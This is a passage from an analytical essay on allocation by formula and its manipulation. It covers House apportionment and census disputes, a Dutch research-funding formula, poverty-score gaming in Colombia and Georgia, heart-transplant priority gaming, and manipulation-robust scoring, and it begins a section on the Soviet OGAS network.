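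Making rank more visible encouraged sabotage. When the screen showed a gold medal for first place and a donkey hat for last, the share of players who sabotaged someone in a given round rose from 7% to 14%, and just over half did it at least once. Charness and colleagues then repeated the medal version but showed players their rivals' scores only to within two points. Sabotage did not fall, so an allocator that publishes rough bands instead of exact scores might not make people less competitive.

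The idea that lower material stakes make rivalry milder is better supported. In the simulated offices of Corgnet and colleagues, fewer employees exaggerated their output under equal pay. CUSP's *Why do we still worship at the altar of economic growth* argues that unequal outcomes raise the stakes of ranking high enough to get, say, one of the best 10% of jobs. An allocator that narrows the gap between first and last place should therefore reduce the effort people put into coming first, even if some still compete for pride.

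### What economists expect AI to leave scarce

If AI makes most goods cheap, people may compete more for whatever it cannot make more of. In *What will be scarce*, the economist Alex Imas expects spending to shift towards the "relational sector", which includes work such as teaching, nursing, therapy and live performance, where part of the value comes from a person doing it.

Part of the argument rests on experiments about exclusivity. Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not have it. The buyers were anonymous, so they were not showing off. In a later experiment with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. A human-made print was worth 44% more to them if it was the only copy instead of one of many, but an AI-made print was worth only 21% more.

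If Imas is right, people may compete for jobs in the relational sector. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* suggests that people would get these jobs through people they know. Personal connections would matter much as they did under *blat*, even if a machine allocated everything else fairly.

Philip Trammell, another economist, doubts that human services will dominate in the long run. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run* (2026), he imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects AI to keep inventing things that people want. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said that economists lack the data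 to predict the outcome, including measurements of how much people would pay to keep a human involved in each kind of work.

The Forethought essay also lists goods that would stay scarce without any human labour, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and uncrowded transport routes. Another group, which Trammell calls "contest goods", includes legal services, cybersecurity, marketing and weapons. Their value depends on having more than a rival. If AI doubles everyone's supply of marketing, for example, each firm's share of attention stays the same. Each unit is then worth about half as much, so total spending on marketing need not fall, however cheap it becomes. Some contests may fade, because once both sides in a lawsuit have plenty of legal help, more makes little difference. But if the larger army almost always wins, countries could spend an ever greater share of their income on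 weapons.

Trammell expects the rich to compete for status at first by bidding up the prices of scarce goods. Later they may compete mainly through what they own, such as sports teams, space companies or the largest fortune. People who prefer this kind of contest save and invest more, so over time they would hold a growing share of wealth. In principle, just two people competing to own the most capital could push almost all income towards the owners of capital. An AI system that handed out consumer goods would not affect their contest unless it also controlled who owned the capital.

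## Choosing the formula: seats in Congress and research money

The US House of Representatives has 435 voting members, so one state can gain a seat only if another loses one. For most of its history the House had no such limit, and after each census Congress argued about how many seats to add and how to divide them among the states, until a 1929 law made the process automatic. boyd uses this law to argue that formulas only move manipulation into the data, a claim we can check against nearly a century of experience.

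### How the bargaining broke down

The Constitution requires Congress to divide seats among the states by population, with at least one for each state, but does not specify how to round a fair share such as 8.55 seats to a whole number. Congress first used Thomas Jefferson's method, which drops all fractions and so favours large states, such as Jefferson's own Virginia. Later it mostly used Alexander Hamilton's, which gives the leftover seats to the states with the largest fractions. In 1881 a census official found that under Hamilton's method Alabama would get eight seats in a House of 299 members but only seven in a House of 300. By 1911 Congress had switched to Daniel Webster's method, which rounds each share to the nearest whole number.

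Each division of seats was a political settlement, whatever the method. The 1911 act, which Arizona State University (2020) reproduces, set the size of the House at 433 and listed each state's seats. Congress had picked a size at which no state would lose a seat. Two more seats, for Arizona and New Mexico, brought the total to 435.

Members of Congress could not agree on how to divide House seats after the 1920 census, so they passed no new division and the 1930 elections still used the 1910 figures. The 1920 count showed that most Americans now lived in towns and cities, and a House of 435 would have taken seats from eleven states. Rural members questioned the count, partly because enumerators had gone out in January, when many farm workers were away. Others opposed enlarging the House again. Experts offered little help, since the Harvard mathematician Edward Huntington and the Cornell statistician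 Walter Willcox spent much of the decade quarreling bitterly in public over the right formula.

Before the 1929 law, deadlock in Congress blocked any change in how House seats were divided among the states. Under the law, the President would send Congress the census figures and the number of seats the formula gave each state in a House of the existing size. That division would take effect unless Congress passed another plan.

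Congress still had to choose the formula. Webster's method and Huntington's, now known as Huntington-Hill, gave identical results for 1930. For 1940 they differed by one seat, which Webster's method gave to Michigan and Huntington-Hill to Arkansas. Arkansas reliably elected Democrats, while Republicans had a good chance in Michigan. The Democratic majority made Huntington-Hill permanent in November 1941, when members of Congress knew exactly who would gain from it. In their history *Fair Representation*, Michel Balinski and Peyton Young report that the vote followed party lines, except that Michigan's Democrats opposed the change.

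### Two ways to round

Both methods can hand out seats one at a time. Every state starts with one seat. The next seat goes to the state with the highest priority value, which depends on its population, P, and the number of seats it already holds, n:

- Webster: P / (n + 0.5)
- Huntington-Hill: P / √(n(n + 1))

Suppose a large state with 855,000 people and a small one with 145,000 share ten seats. Under either method, the large state gets eight of the first nine seats and the small state gets one. They then compete for the tenth.

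| | Webster | Huntington-Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Large state's claim to a ninth seat | 855,000 / 8.5 = 100,588 | 855,000 / √72 = 100,763 |
| Small state's claim to a second seat | 145,000 / 1.5 = 96,667 | 145,000 / √2 = 102,530 |
| Final division | 9 and 1 | 8 and 2 |

Huntington-Hill divides the small state's population by 1.41 instead of 1.5, which raises its claim by about 6%, while the large state's claim rises by only 0.2%. The difference between the methods shrinks as a state gains seats, so Huntington-Hill mostly helps states with very few seats.

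Each method is fairer by its own measure. Webster's method minimizes the difference in seats per person between the two states, so it chooses 9–1. Under that division, the large state has 10.5 seats per million people and the small state has 6.9, a gap of 3.6. Under 8–2, the figures are 9.4 and 13.8, a gap of 4.4. Huntington-Hill minimizes the ratio instead, so it chooses 8–2, which gives the better-represented state 1.47 times as many seats per person as the other, compared with 1.53 times under 9–1.

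Mathematics cannot settle whether the gap or the ratio matters more. A National Academy of Sciences panel nevertheless called Huntington-Hill neutral in 1929, partly because it came third when the panel ranked five methods from most favourable to large states to most favourable to small ones, though a different list could have had a different method in the middle. Another panel, including the mathematician John von Neumann, recommended the same method in 1948, according to EBSCO's *Congressional representation and mathematics*. Balinski and Young argued that it favours small states, and in 2001 Young urged Congress to bring back Webster's method.

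### The quiet over seat numbers

Congress has not gone back to bargaining over seats. The procedure divided them after all eight censuses from 1950 to 2020, and it requires no vote. The President reports the result, and the clerk of the House has 15 days to send each governor a certificate. Apart from a temporary increase when Alaska and Hawaii became states, the House has stayed at 435 members. Huckabee (2001) noted in *The House of Representatives Apportionment Formula* that modern Congresses have rarely considered the formula. Montana challenged it in court after the state lost one of its two seats following the 1990 census. A lower court sided with Montana, but in 1992 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld Congress's right to choose the method.

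Milgrom and Roberts's condition for a peaceful rule helps explain this. Changing the formula takes a new law, and nobody knows long before a census which method will favour which state. The two methods also usually differ by only a seat or two, so the choice matters little to most states, and in the lottery model of contests a small prize attracts little spending.

The lack of dispute over the size of the House is harder to interpret. The average district grew from about 210,000 people after the 1910 census to 761,000 after the 2020 one. History News Network's *House Arrest* summarizes a report by the historian Dan Bouk, who argues that the automatic procedure has created a lasting imbalance of power in Congress. In 2020, a commission of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended adding at least 50 seats, but Congress has not done so. Sitting members have little reason to dilute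 their own votes, and voters who don't know that the House used to grow are unlikely to demand more seats.

Difficult mathematics is probably not what keeps people out. In an interview for Scola's *The entire U.S. is built on algorithmic governance*, Bouk said most members of Congress probably cannot fully understand the formula but can judge it reasonably because they see its effects.

### Disputes about the count

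With the formula and the number of seats fixed, a state can gain a seat only through the population figures, and very small differences can matter. New York lost a seat after the 2020 census, but would have kept it if the census had counted 89 more people there and the other states' figures had stayed the same. Minnesota would have lost a seat instead.

The census is nowhere near that accurate. In a follow-up survey, the Census Bureau estimated that it had overcounted New York's population by 3.4% and Minnesota's by 3.8%, and undercounted Florida's by 3.5% and Texas's by 1.9%. New York's overcount was well over half a million people, thousands of times the margin that decided the seat. The errors also differed by race and ethnicity. The Bureau missed about 5% of Hispanic residents and 3.3% of Black residents, while it counted 1.6% too many non-Hispanic white residents. It cannot use these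 estimates to correct the division of seats, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that federal law forbids sampling for that purpose.

Imputation, which fills gaps in the count with statistical estimates, has also caused disputes. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* explains that census staff first send forms to every known address, then visit the homes that do not reply, consult government records and ask neighbours or landlords. If an address remains unresolved, the Bureau estimates how many people live there, for instance from a similar home nearby. In 2000 this added about 1.2 million people, or 0.4% of the population, and moved one seat from Utah to North Carolina. Utah sued, and in 2002 the Supreme Court allowed the practice.

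Despite that ruling, Representative Byron Donalds of Florida and two political groups in the state sued in September 2025 over the statistical methods used in the 2020 census. They lost before a three-judge court in July 2026 and appealed to the Supreme Court. The Department of Justice has asked the justices to uphold the lower court's decision, arguing that the plaintiffs had no standing and had sued too late.

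States have also fought over who counts as their residents. Until 1970 the Census Bureau almost never assigned federal staff serving abroad to a home state. During the Vietnam War it began to count members of the armed forces in the states they had declared when they joined. In 1990 a similar policy moved a seat from Massachusetts to Washington, and Massachusetts took the government to the Supreme Court and lost. The rules about who counts as a resident give officials a good deal of discretion, even though the formula gives them none.

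### Whether to count noncitizens

The current dispute began with the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a rule proposed in September for the 2030 census. It would exclude noncitizens without green cards from the figures that determine House seats. This group includes people in the country illegally, foreign students, refugees and workers on temporary visas. In 2020 the Bureau counted foreign citizens where they lived and slept most of the time, without asking whether they were there legally.

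The Constitution requires a count of the "whole number of persons in each State". The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organization, argues that this covers everyone who lives there, and that every census since 1790 has counted people regardless of citizenship. The Bureau replies that "persons in each State" has always meant people with their usual residence there. In the Massachusetts case, the Supreme Court wrote that usual residence could include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place". The Bureau now argues that people without permanent status lack a sufficient tie. But the Court used the phrase to let the government include soldiers abroad, and it has not decided whether the same reasoning can exclude people living in the country.

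Besides changing the treatment of noncitizens, the proposal would redefine usual residence, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). A person's usual residence would be the place where they lawfully spent the most days between January 3 and April 1, with tax records as evidence. The proposal would also ban questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 form.

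Neither party can be sure of gaining seats. Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center estimate from 2020 that California, Florida and Texas might each lose a seat if unauthorized immigrants were left out, to the benefit of Alabama, Minnesota and Ohio. It also cites a 2025 study that found a roughly neutral effect on party control of the House since 1980. Neither estimate covered legal immigrants with temporary status, whom the proposal would also exclude. A New York Times analysis included them, and Political Wire's *Trump’s Census Proposal Could Cut Seats From Red States* (2026) quotes its finding that Texas could still lose a seat.

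The parties have nevertheless taken sides. In comments to the Bureau, 153 House Democrats opposed the rule and 45 House Republicans supported it. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a coalition campaigning against the proposal, counted 149,928 comments by the November 2 deadline, and The Census Project reports that most were hostile. Missouri had sued to have unauthorized immigrants left out, but Schneider (2026) reported that the state withdrew its case in September because the proposal offered much of what it wanted. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, said the state was considering legal action.

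At the start of December 2026 the rule was still a proposal. The Bureau must send Congress the census topics by April 2027 and the exact questions a year later.

### Did the fight move?

This history supports part of boyd's argument. States, parties and campaign groups now argue much more about the count than about the formula, and the winners can gain seats. The dispute over noncitizens takes the form of a dispute about data, but it is partly about the objective, because it concerns whom the House represents. People who agree on how many foreign students live in Texas can still disagree about whether those students should count toward its House seats.

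The evidence that the 1929 law caused these fights is weaker. Members of Congress were already questioning the accuracy of the census in the 1920s, and some proposed leaving out aliens while they debated the law itself, so these quarrels began before the formula took effect. The first big wave of lawsuits over undercounting followed the 1980 census, half a century after the law. By then the count also mattered because the Supreme Court had required districts of equal population in the 1960s and many federal funding formulas relied on census figures. States and cities would have had good reason to fight over the count even if Congress still divided the seats itself.

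Disputes since 1929 have also been over fewer seats. Before then, members argued about the size of the House and the seats of every state, and in the 1920s they went a decade without agreeing on a new division. The lawsuits by Massachusetts and Utah each concerned one seat, and Pew's estimate of the effect of counting unauthorized immigrants concerned three out of 435. Nobody has measured the total effort before or after the change, and some of today's effort has other uses. California spent about $187 million encouraging people to take part in the 2020 census, which can make the count more accurate. But boyd's argument does not account for eight censuses in which seats changed hands without a vote. The formula greatly reduced the contest in Congress over dividing the seats, while the contest over the data grew for several reasons.

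### Research money by formula

A formula can also increase competition, particularly when people can improve their own figures. Dix, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Allocation*, studied a Dutch university medical centre that used a formula to allocate half of its departments' research budget. They held ten interviews and two focus groups with researchers and administrators, and read internal documents.

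The centre had long distributed a small part of the money according to doctorates and externally funded posts. Much of the rest followed historical budgets, which reflected old decisions about who deserved more. The dean thought this unfair. Numbers were also attractive because, according to one professor, researchers all wanted to tell the dean that their research was the best in the world. In 2015 and 2016 the board worked out a new system with researchers and financial controllers. Departments would pay for their floor space and overheads. Half of the research budget would depend on how many associate and full professors they employed, and the other half on four measures.

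| Measure | Weight | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 40% | Average outside funding over three years, excluding money from drug companies |
| Doctorates | 20% | Average number of dissertations over three years |
| Citations | 20% | Articles, adjusted for author position and for citations compared with the norm in the subfield |
| Top journals | 20% | Articles, adjusted for author position and for the journal's rank in its field |

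A department's score relative to the others determined what the centre called its "market share". If every department published 10% more, none would gain any money. A state's seats in Congress also depend on its share of the population, but a state cannot easily add residents, whereas a department can try to produce more articles or claim more credit for them.

The credit rules made rank among co-authors more valuable. The first author of an article earned 30% of the credit, the second and last authors 20% each, and all the others shared the remaining 30%. On an article with ten authors, the first author earned seven times as much credit as one in the middle. A senior researcher told Dix and colleagues that the department should claim all the first and last places, because otherwise it would lose money and have to dismiss people. Articles in journals outside the top quarter of their field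 earned nothing on the top-journals measure, although they still counted towards the citation measure. Researchers described looking for a field in which their article would reach a top-quarter journal, even if the most suitable readers were elsewhere. Claiming the best author places and choosing a field in this way are both influence activities.

The biomedical departments, which work with cells, proteins and DNA, fared worst. They need expensive equipment, animals and chemicals, and a failed experiment can ruin a whole doctorate. A financial controller said doctorates there usually took five years, compared with three in clinical departments. Researchers with large health databases could write many articles in the time a laboratory needed for one. Patient organizations also saw less point in funding molecular research. Because grants carried the largest weight in the formula, departments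 that won few of them also lost internal money, and some were eventually at risk of closing.

Dix and colleagues describe a clash between two ideas of fairness. Supporters of the formula appealed to what the researchers call market fairness, the idea that departments should compete under the same rules, pay for what they use and earn rewards for results, without privileges left over from the past. Critics appealed to epistemic fairness, which holds that fields produce knowledge in different ways, so the same measure treats them unequally. Better data would not have settled this, because everyone could agree on the number of articles and still disagree about whether a laboratory's single article should count for as much as a database team's twenty.

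The interviews show what people thought the formula did, but they do not measure how much time people spent chasing credit or had previously spent lobbying the dean. The formula was clearly short-lived. In 2018 a new board cut the share of the budget tied to the four measures from 50% to 10% rather than let departments go bankrupt. Congress would have needed a new law to make a comparable change.

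Some researchers also felt wronged by the cut. One professor acknowledged that some research attracts money more easily, but said it did not feel right for good performance to go unrewarded. By the time of the study, the board had asked a committee to reconsider the system, and heads of department were pressing for a gradual return to the larger share.

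## Supplying the data: poverty scores and transplant lists

A Dutch department raised its score by claiming more author credit, without producing any more research. Families who apply for welfare and doctors who put patients on a transplant list can also be tempted to distort what they report, because the facts they supply decide who gets help. Soviet factory managers did this when they gave their planners false output figures.

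### When a false answer pays

Suppose a government gives each family a poverty score, lower for poorer families, and those scoring 47 or less qualify for a benefit worth b. Let c be the burden of falsely lowering a score by one point, in effort, bribes or the risk of getting caught. A family whose true score is 52 needs five false points, so it misreports if 5c is less than b. In general, a family with a true score of s, above 47, misreports if (s − 47) × c is less than b.

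If b is 100 and c is 25, the families at 48, 49 and 50 misreport. The family at 52 does not, because lowering its score by five points would take 125 in effort, which is more than b. Publishing the formula lowers c, since people learn which answers matter and stop wasting effort on the rest. If c falls to 10, every family from 48 to 56 misreports. With one family at each score, the total effort put into misreporting rises from 150 to 450, so making it easier to lie can increase the total effort that goes into lying. None of these families gains anything by going below 47, so scores should pile up at 47 and thin out just above it.

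Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players. One player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other, Contestant, sees the rule and changes the facts about themselves if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort this takes. Jury wants to judge Contestant by the original facts. For example, a school might notice that children from homes with many books tend to do well, and admit pupils on that basis. Parents who find out can buy books that nobody reads, and the number of books at home then predicts much less well how a child will do.

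### Colombia's break at 47

From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed people door to door for a Census of the Poor. Software from the central government turned their answers about housing, schooling, income and household members into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or below could get subsidized health insurance and, later, other benefits such as school subsidies and food for the elderly. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover 2010) examined the records of about 18 million urban residents, roughly 40% of the country's population.

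In the early years, many Colombians thought an interview was enough to qualify. Interviews became much more frequent around mayoral elections, especially before the 1997 election. Camacho and Conover consider this strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since mayors were allowed to choose when to hold interviews.

Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998 a sharp break appeared in the scores, with many more people just below the cut-off than just above it, and the break grew over the following years. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so in most cases the false information was in the answers and nobody had simply typed in a lower score.

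Camacho and Conover looked for municipalities where an unusually large share of families had given almost the same answers in the same month. They identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar records. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of the people in a 1993 national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. Their records all showed a score of 31, the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Families copying from their neighbours could hardly have produced this pattern, but an official who knows one set of answers that works can enter it thousands of times with almost no extra effort.

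The break was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitiveness was associated with a break about 0.18 standard deviations larger in the six months before the next election. There was no such association in the preceding six months, or in the same months a year earlier. Colombian mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party's candidate or prepare to run for another post.

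Manipulation also seemed to be lower where more people were watching. The break was 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations smaller for each standard deviation increase in community organizations or newspaper circulation. This evidence is weaker than the link with close elections, which comes from changes within the same municipalities, because it compares different municipalities that may also differ in other ways.

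Camacho and Conover also checked for innocent explanations. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, but these do not produce a jump at 47. A recession in 1999 made people poorer, but scores from separate household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to lie, were spread smoothly around the cut-off. The mix of neighbourhoods that municipalities visited stayed roughly constant, so a move to poorer areas does not explain the jump either.

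By a rough estimate, three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of around 7% of the health and social security budget. This is stronger evidence for the relocation claim than the American census disputes, because the break appeared only after officials learned the formula. But the study does not measure how much effort politicians put into handing out benefits before the score existed, so it cannot show whether total effort rose. Camacho and Conover also leave open whether the changes did harm overall, since some who gained may have been in real need.

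### Georgia's hidden livestock

In the country of Georgia, households themselves manipulated their poverty scores. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, studied a programme whose monthly payments fall in steps as a family's score rises, with an especially large drop at 65,000. A family that thinks its score is wrong can ask for another interview after a year.

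The first scores showed no unusual pattern around the cut-offs. After the repeat interviews, scores bunched just below 65,000, but not at the smaller steps at 57,000 and 60,000. About 10% of families just below 65,000 had asked for another interview, compared with 30% just above it. The share of families whom the welfare agency re-interviewed for its own reasons did not jump at 65,000.

A family that asks for another interview may not be cheating, since one that narrowly missed a large payment has a strong reason to challenge an honest mistake, while one that gained from a mistake will probably keep quiet. The answers in the second interview are stronger evidence. Families that had asked for it became much less likely to report livestock, compared with families that the agency had called back. Their reported land and buildings, which are harder to hide, did not change in the same way. Some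 families may have sold their animals, but McConnell and Millán-Quijano think that many hid them.

The families who responded to the cut-off were more often rural and somewhat poorer than others near it. Households in the sample had a total income of only about $100 a month. Manipulation added at least 25% to what the government had initially spent on this group. In Colombia, politicians used the data to compete for votes, but these Georgian families mainly wanted money, and nothing in the study suggests that they cared about ranking above their neighbours.

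### Heart patients and their devices

A doctor can raise a patient's priority by choosing a different treatment, without reporting anything false. In October 2018 the United States replaced its three priority levels for adult heart-transplant candidates with six statuses, numbered from 1, the most urgent. A patient's status depends partly on the device that supports their heart. Patients with a balloon pump in the main artery now qualified for status 2, while stable patients with a long-term implanted pump moved down to status 4.

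Treatment changed accordingly. In *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) report that the share of patients who had a balloon pump while waiting for a transplant rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* notes that implanted pumps became less common on the waiting list. In *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy*, Ran, Chung and Anderson (2021) reported that transplant centres had listed significantly more patients with devices at the two highest levels than expected. Anagnostides and colleagues call this the "device game". Balloon pumps can cause bleeding and reduce the blood supply to abdominal organs, so moving up the list may harm the patient.

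Centres can also ask for an exception if they believe a patient's case is as urgent as those at a higher level. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* lists growing dependence on exceptions among the problems the 2018 rules were supposed to fix. Instead, *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of listings with an exception rose to about 30–40%. The study covered 8,269 patients whose centres requested exceptions between October 2018 and the end of 2023. Regional boards of transplant professionals approved 96.9% of the applications.

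The patient moves up as soon as the centre applies, and the board reviews the request later. A quarter of the patients received a heart before the board received the paperwork. The board eventually turned down requests for 115 of them. Without the exceptions, those 115 hearts could have gone first to some of the 7,381 candidates whom these patients had bypassed.

### Gaming or better care

Doctors clearly responded to the new rules, but their patients may still have needed the treatment. Some of the change may have had medical causes. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* suggests that new technology kept very sick patients alive long enough for a transplant, and that the rules gave these patients priority, as intended. It covers high-urgency patients who were not on a heart-lung machine. After 2018, fewer of them died or deteriorated while waiting, and three-year survival after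 a transplant was about the same as before.

The evidence on exceptions is also mixed. Ahn and colleagues point to earlier findings that patients with exceptions are less likely to die while waiting than patients who meet the standard criteria. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found this at statuses 1 and 2, but found that patients with exceptions were more likely to die at statuses 3 and 4. Even at statuses 1 and 2, their death rates were much closer to those of other patients at the same status than to those of patients at lower statuses. Their placement was therefore roughly right, given that there were only six statuses.

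Patients with certain rarer heart diseases are a particularly difficult case. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* found that most joined the list at status 4 but tended to be at status 2 when they received a heart. They seem to have moved up by being given balloon pumps rather than through the exceptions that the rules provide for them. More of them received transplants, and their short-term results did not get worse. A doctor could reasonably see this as correcting a rule that had given these patients too little priority, while someone lower on the list could see it as gaming.

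The best evidence of gaming comes from before 2018. A *JACC* study covered by Cardiovascular Business reports that heart transplant centres with more local competitors had higher rates of "potential overtreatment", meaning treatment that raised a patient's priority without a clear medical need. Differences between patients did not explain the variation between centres. Patients at the centres that treated most aggressively waited a median of 146 days for a heart, compared with 412 days at the least aggressive centres, and more of them survived. A doctor who refused to overtreat could therefore have harmed their own patients. Centres were already competing in this way when the 2018 rules changed which devices gave an advantage.

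Centres also compete for rank. A national registry grades them twice a year on a five-level public scale, based on waiting-list deaths, transplant rates and how many transplanted organs still work after a year. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a centre with a poor grade can lose its insurance contracts. Centres therefore have reasons besides saving their patients to move them up the list.

### Keeping the formula secret

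Colombia started a second poverty census in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. It also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in some municipalities. Secrecy makes it harder for local officials to work out which answers produce a qualifying score, but families can still guess that they should look poor. Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulated the second census.

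Hardt and colleagues argue that secrets leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule by watching its decisions. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, retell a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to study a lender's loan approvals, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Ordinary applicants do not have that much time or equipment. A secret formula also makes it harder for them to notice when they have been refused a loan by mistake.

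Organizations often combine secrecy with retraining, which means refitting the formula after people change their behaviour. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the formula never stabilized. It gave a lot of weight to an easily faked behaviour, then very little once people had faked it, then a lot again. Each version fitted the latest data well but made poor decisions once people responded to it.

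### Checking the facts

Checks deter false answers by making them riskier. In McConnell and Millán-Quijano's model, a Georgian family asks for a new interview if p(1 − q)G − qL exceeds the cost of the interview, where p is the chance of a higher payment, q is the chance of getting caught lying, G is the gain from a higher payment and L is the loss from a penalty. Suppose p is 0.5, G is 100 and L is 300. If the agency catches 10% of liars, the family expects to gain 45 − 30 = 15 before the cost of the interview. If the agency catches 20%, the family expects to lose 20, so it does not ask for a new interview.

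The Georgian agency already checks other government records, including births, deaths and formal earnings, and can suspend payments for at least a year, but hiding animals still worked. Asking more questions can also lead to more false answers. When a census in Indonesia added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, according to research that Björkegren and colleagues cite.

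For transplants, Ahn and colleagues want boards to review exceptions before patients move up the list. In 2019, the liver system introduced a national board that does this. Approval rates fell, and deaths on the waiting list did not rise. A national board for children's hearts also has clear guidance, but *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board* found that 35% of children were still listed by exception. The board approved nearly all requests that followed the guidance, which may simply mean that doctors have learned what it accepts.

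Outside scrutiny can work quickly. The regional organizations that collect donor organs may bypass the official order if an organ would otherwise go to waste. For kidneys, they did so in 2% of cases in 2020 and 18% in 2023. After federal officials began to examine the practice in 2025, the rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026, according to Anagnostides and colleagues. They also recommend randomly auditing device use and penalising centres that cannot justify a device, but warn that badly designed audits could have unintended effects.

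### Scores designed to resist manipulation

One way to redesign a score is to reduce the benefit gradually instead of cutting it off at a threshold. In the simple model, the benefit could shrink by 5 for each extra point instead of dropping by 100 after 47. If a false point costs 10, nobody gains by lying. But if it costs 4, every family that receives or could receive the benefit gains from each false point, including families who would have qualified honestly under the old rule. Scores in Georgia did not bunch at the smaller steps, which suggests that a gentler slope can help. American lung allocation already uses a continuous score, and officials are considering one for hearts. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that doctors could still manipulate a continuous score if it depended on treatment. Ahn and colleagues favour a measure of urgency that ignores the choice of treatment.

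Another way is to expect the lies and adjust for them, as the boss in Powell's model does. With b at 100 and c at 10, a family gains from claiming at most nine false points. The government could therefore publish a cut-off of 38, which only families with a true score of 47 or less would find worth reaching. This admits the right families if everyone lies as predicted, but an honest family at 45 gets nothing. The adjustment also fails if some families find lying easier than others. A poor family at 45 with a c of 25 would give up, while a well-connected family at 50 with a c of 5 would qualify.

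Hardt and colleagues have an efficient method for finding nearly optimal rules when the costs of manipulation have a simple structure, as they do here. They proved that the problem is NP-hard for costs in general, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even a rule that no small change would improve can be hard to find.

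Björkegren and colleagues tested a practical version with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app recorded how people used their phones, as many Kenyan lenders do to calculate credit scores. First, the researchers paid participants to change one behaviour at a time, such as making more calls, to measure how hard each was to fake. They then built two kinds of formula to guess traits such as income and intelligence from phone use. The standard kind assumed people would behave as usual, while the resistant kind allowed for faking. Finally, they offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The formulas for income started with a base payment of about 300 shillings and added or subtracted amounts depending on phone use.

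| Behaviour during the week | Difficulty of faking | Standard formula | Resistant formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Each call made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

In the researchers' model, the amount by which people change a behaviour equals the reward for each unit of change divided by the difficulty of changing it. The standard formula should therefore lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts (0.395/0.035), and the resistant formula about three fewer. The resistant formula relies mostly on calls, which are harder to fake.

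Björkegren and colleagues explain in a 2026 appendix that some participants knew only which trait the app was estimating, while others saw the formula in plain words and could use sliders to work out their earnings. Across all traits, the standard formulas missed the correct payment by about $3.78 when secret and $4.64 when participants could see them, an increase of 23%. The resistant formulas missed by $4.13 when participants could see them, 9.3% more than the secret standard formulas. When both kinds were secret, their errors did not clearly differ.

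The experiment shows that a published formula can lose much less accuracy if its designers plan for manipulation. It does not show that the formula was accurate to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income. The rewards were a few dollars a week, and people might go to much more trouble for a large loan or years of welfare payments. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

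People can waste a lot of effort gaming a formula even if it stays accurate. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the study, note that if everyone were equally good at gaming, everyone's behaviour would shift by the same amount and the predictions would be as good as before. The effort would cancel out, like the spending on Frank's suits. A lender that cares only about profits might accept this, although the researchers' method can also count borrowers' wasted effort against a formula if the formula's owner chooses.

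## Who controls the network: the Soviet OGAS project

Several Soviet government agencies fought for control of the All-State Automated System (OGAS), a computer network that none of them ever built. It was meant to collect data from factories and farms across the country and use the data to plan the economy. Its designer, the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev and promoted the project from the early 1960s until his death in 1982.

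### What the network was for

Soviet officials decided what each factory should make and what supplies it should receive. The Central Statistical Administration collected the figures, Gosplan, the state planning committee, drew up the plans, and a ministry ran each industry. *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017) reports that three million officials were trying to keep track of the economy by 1960, and that one forecast suggested the job would need as many people as the entire workforce within 20 years. *How Not to Network a Nation* (Graham, 2016), a review of Benjamin Peters's book of the same name, describes the hope that linked computers could run an economy too complex for people in Moscow offices.

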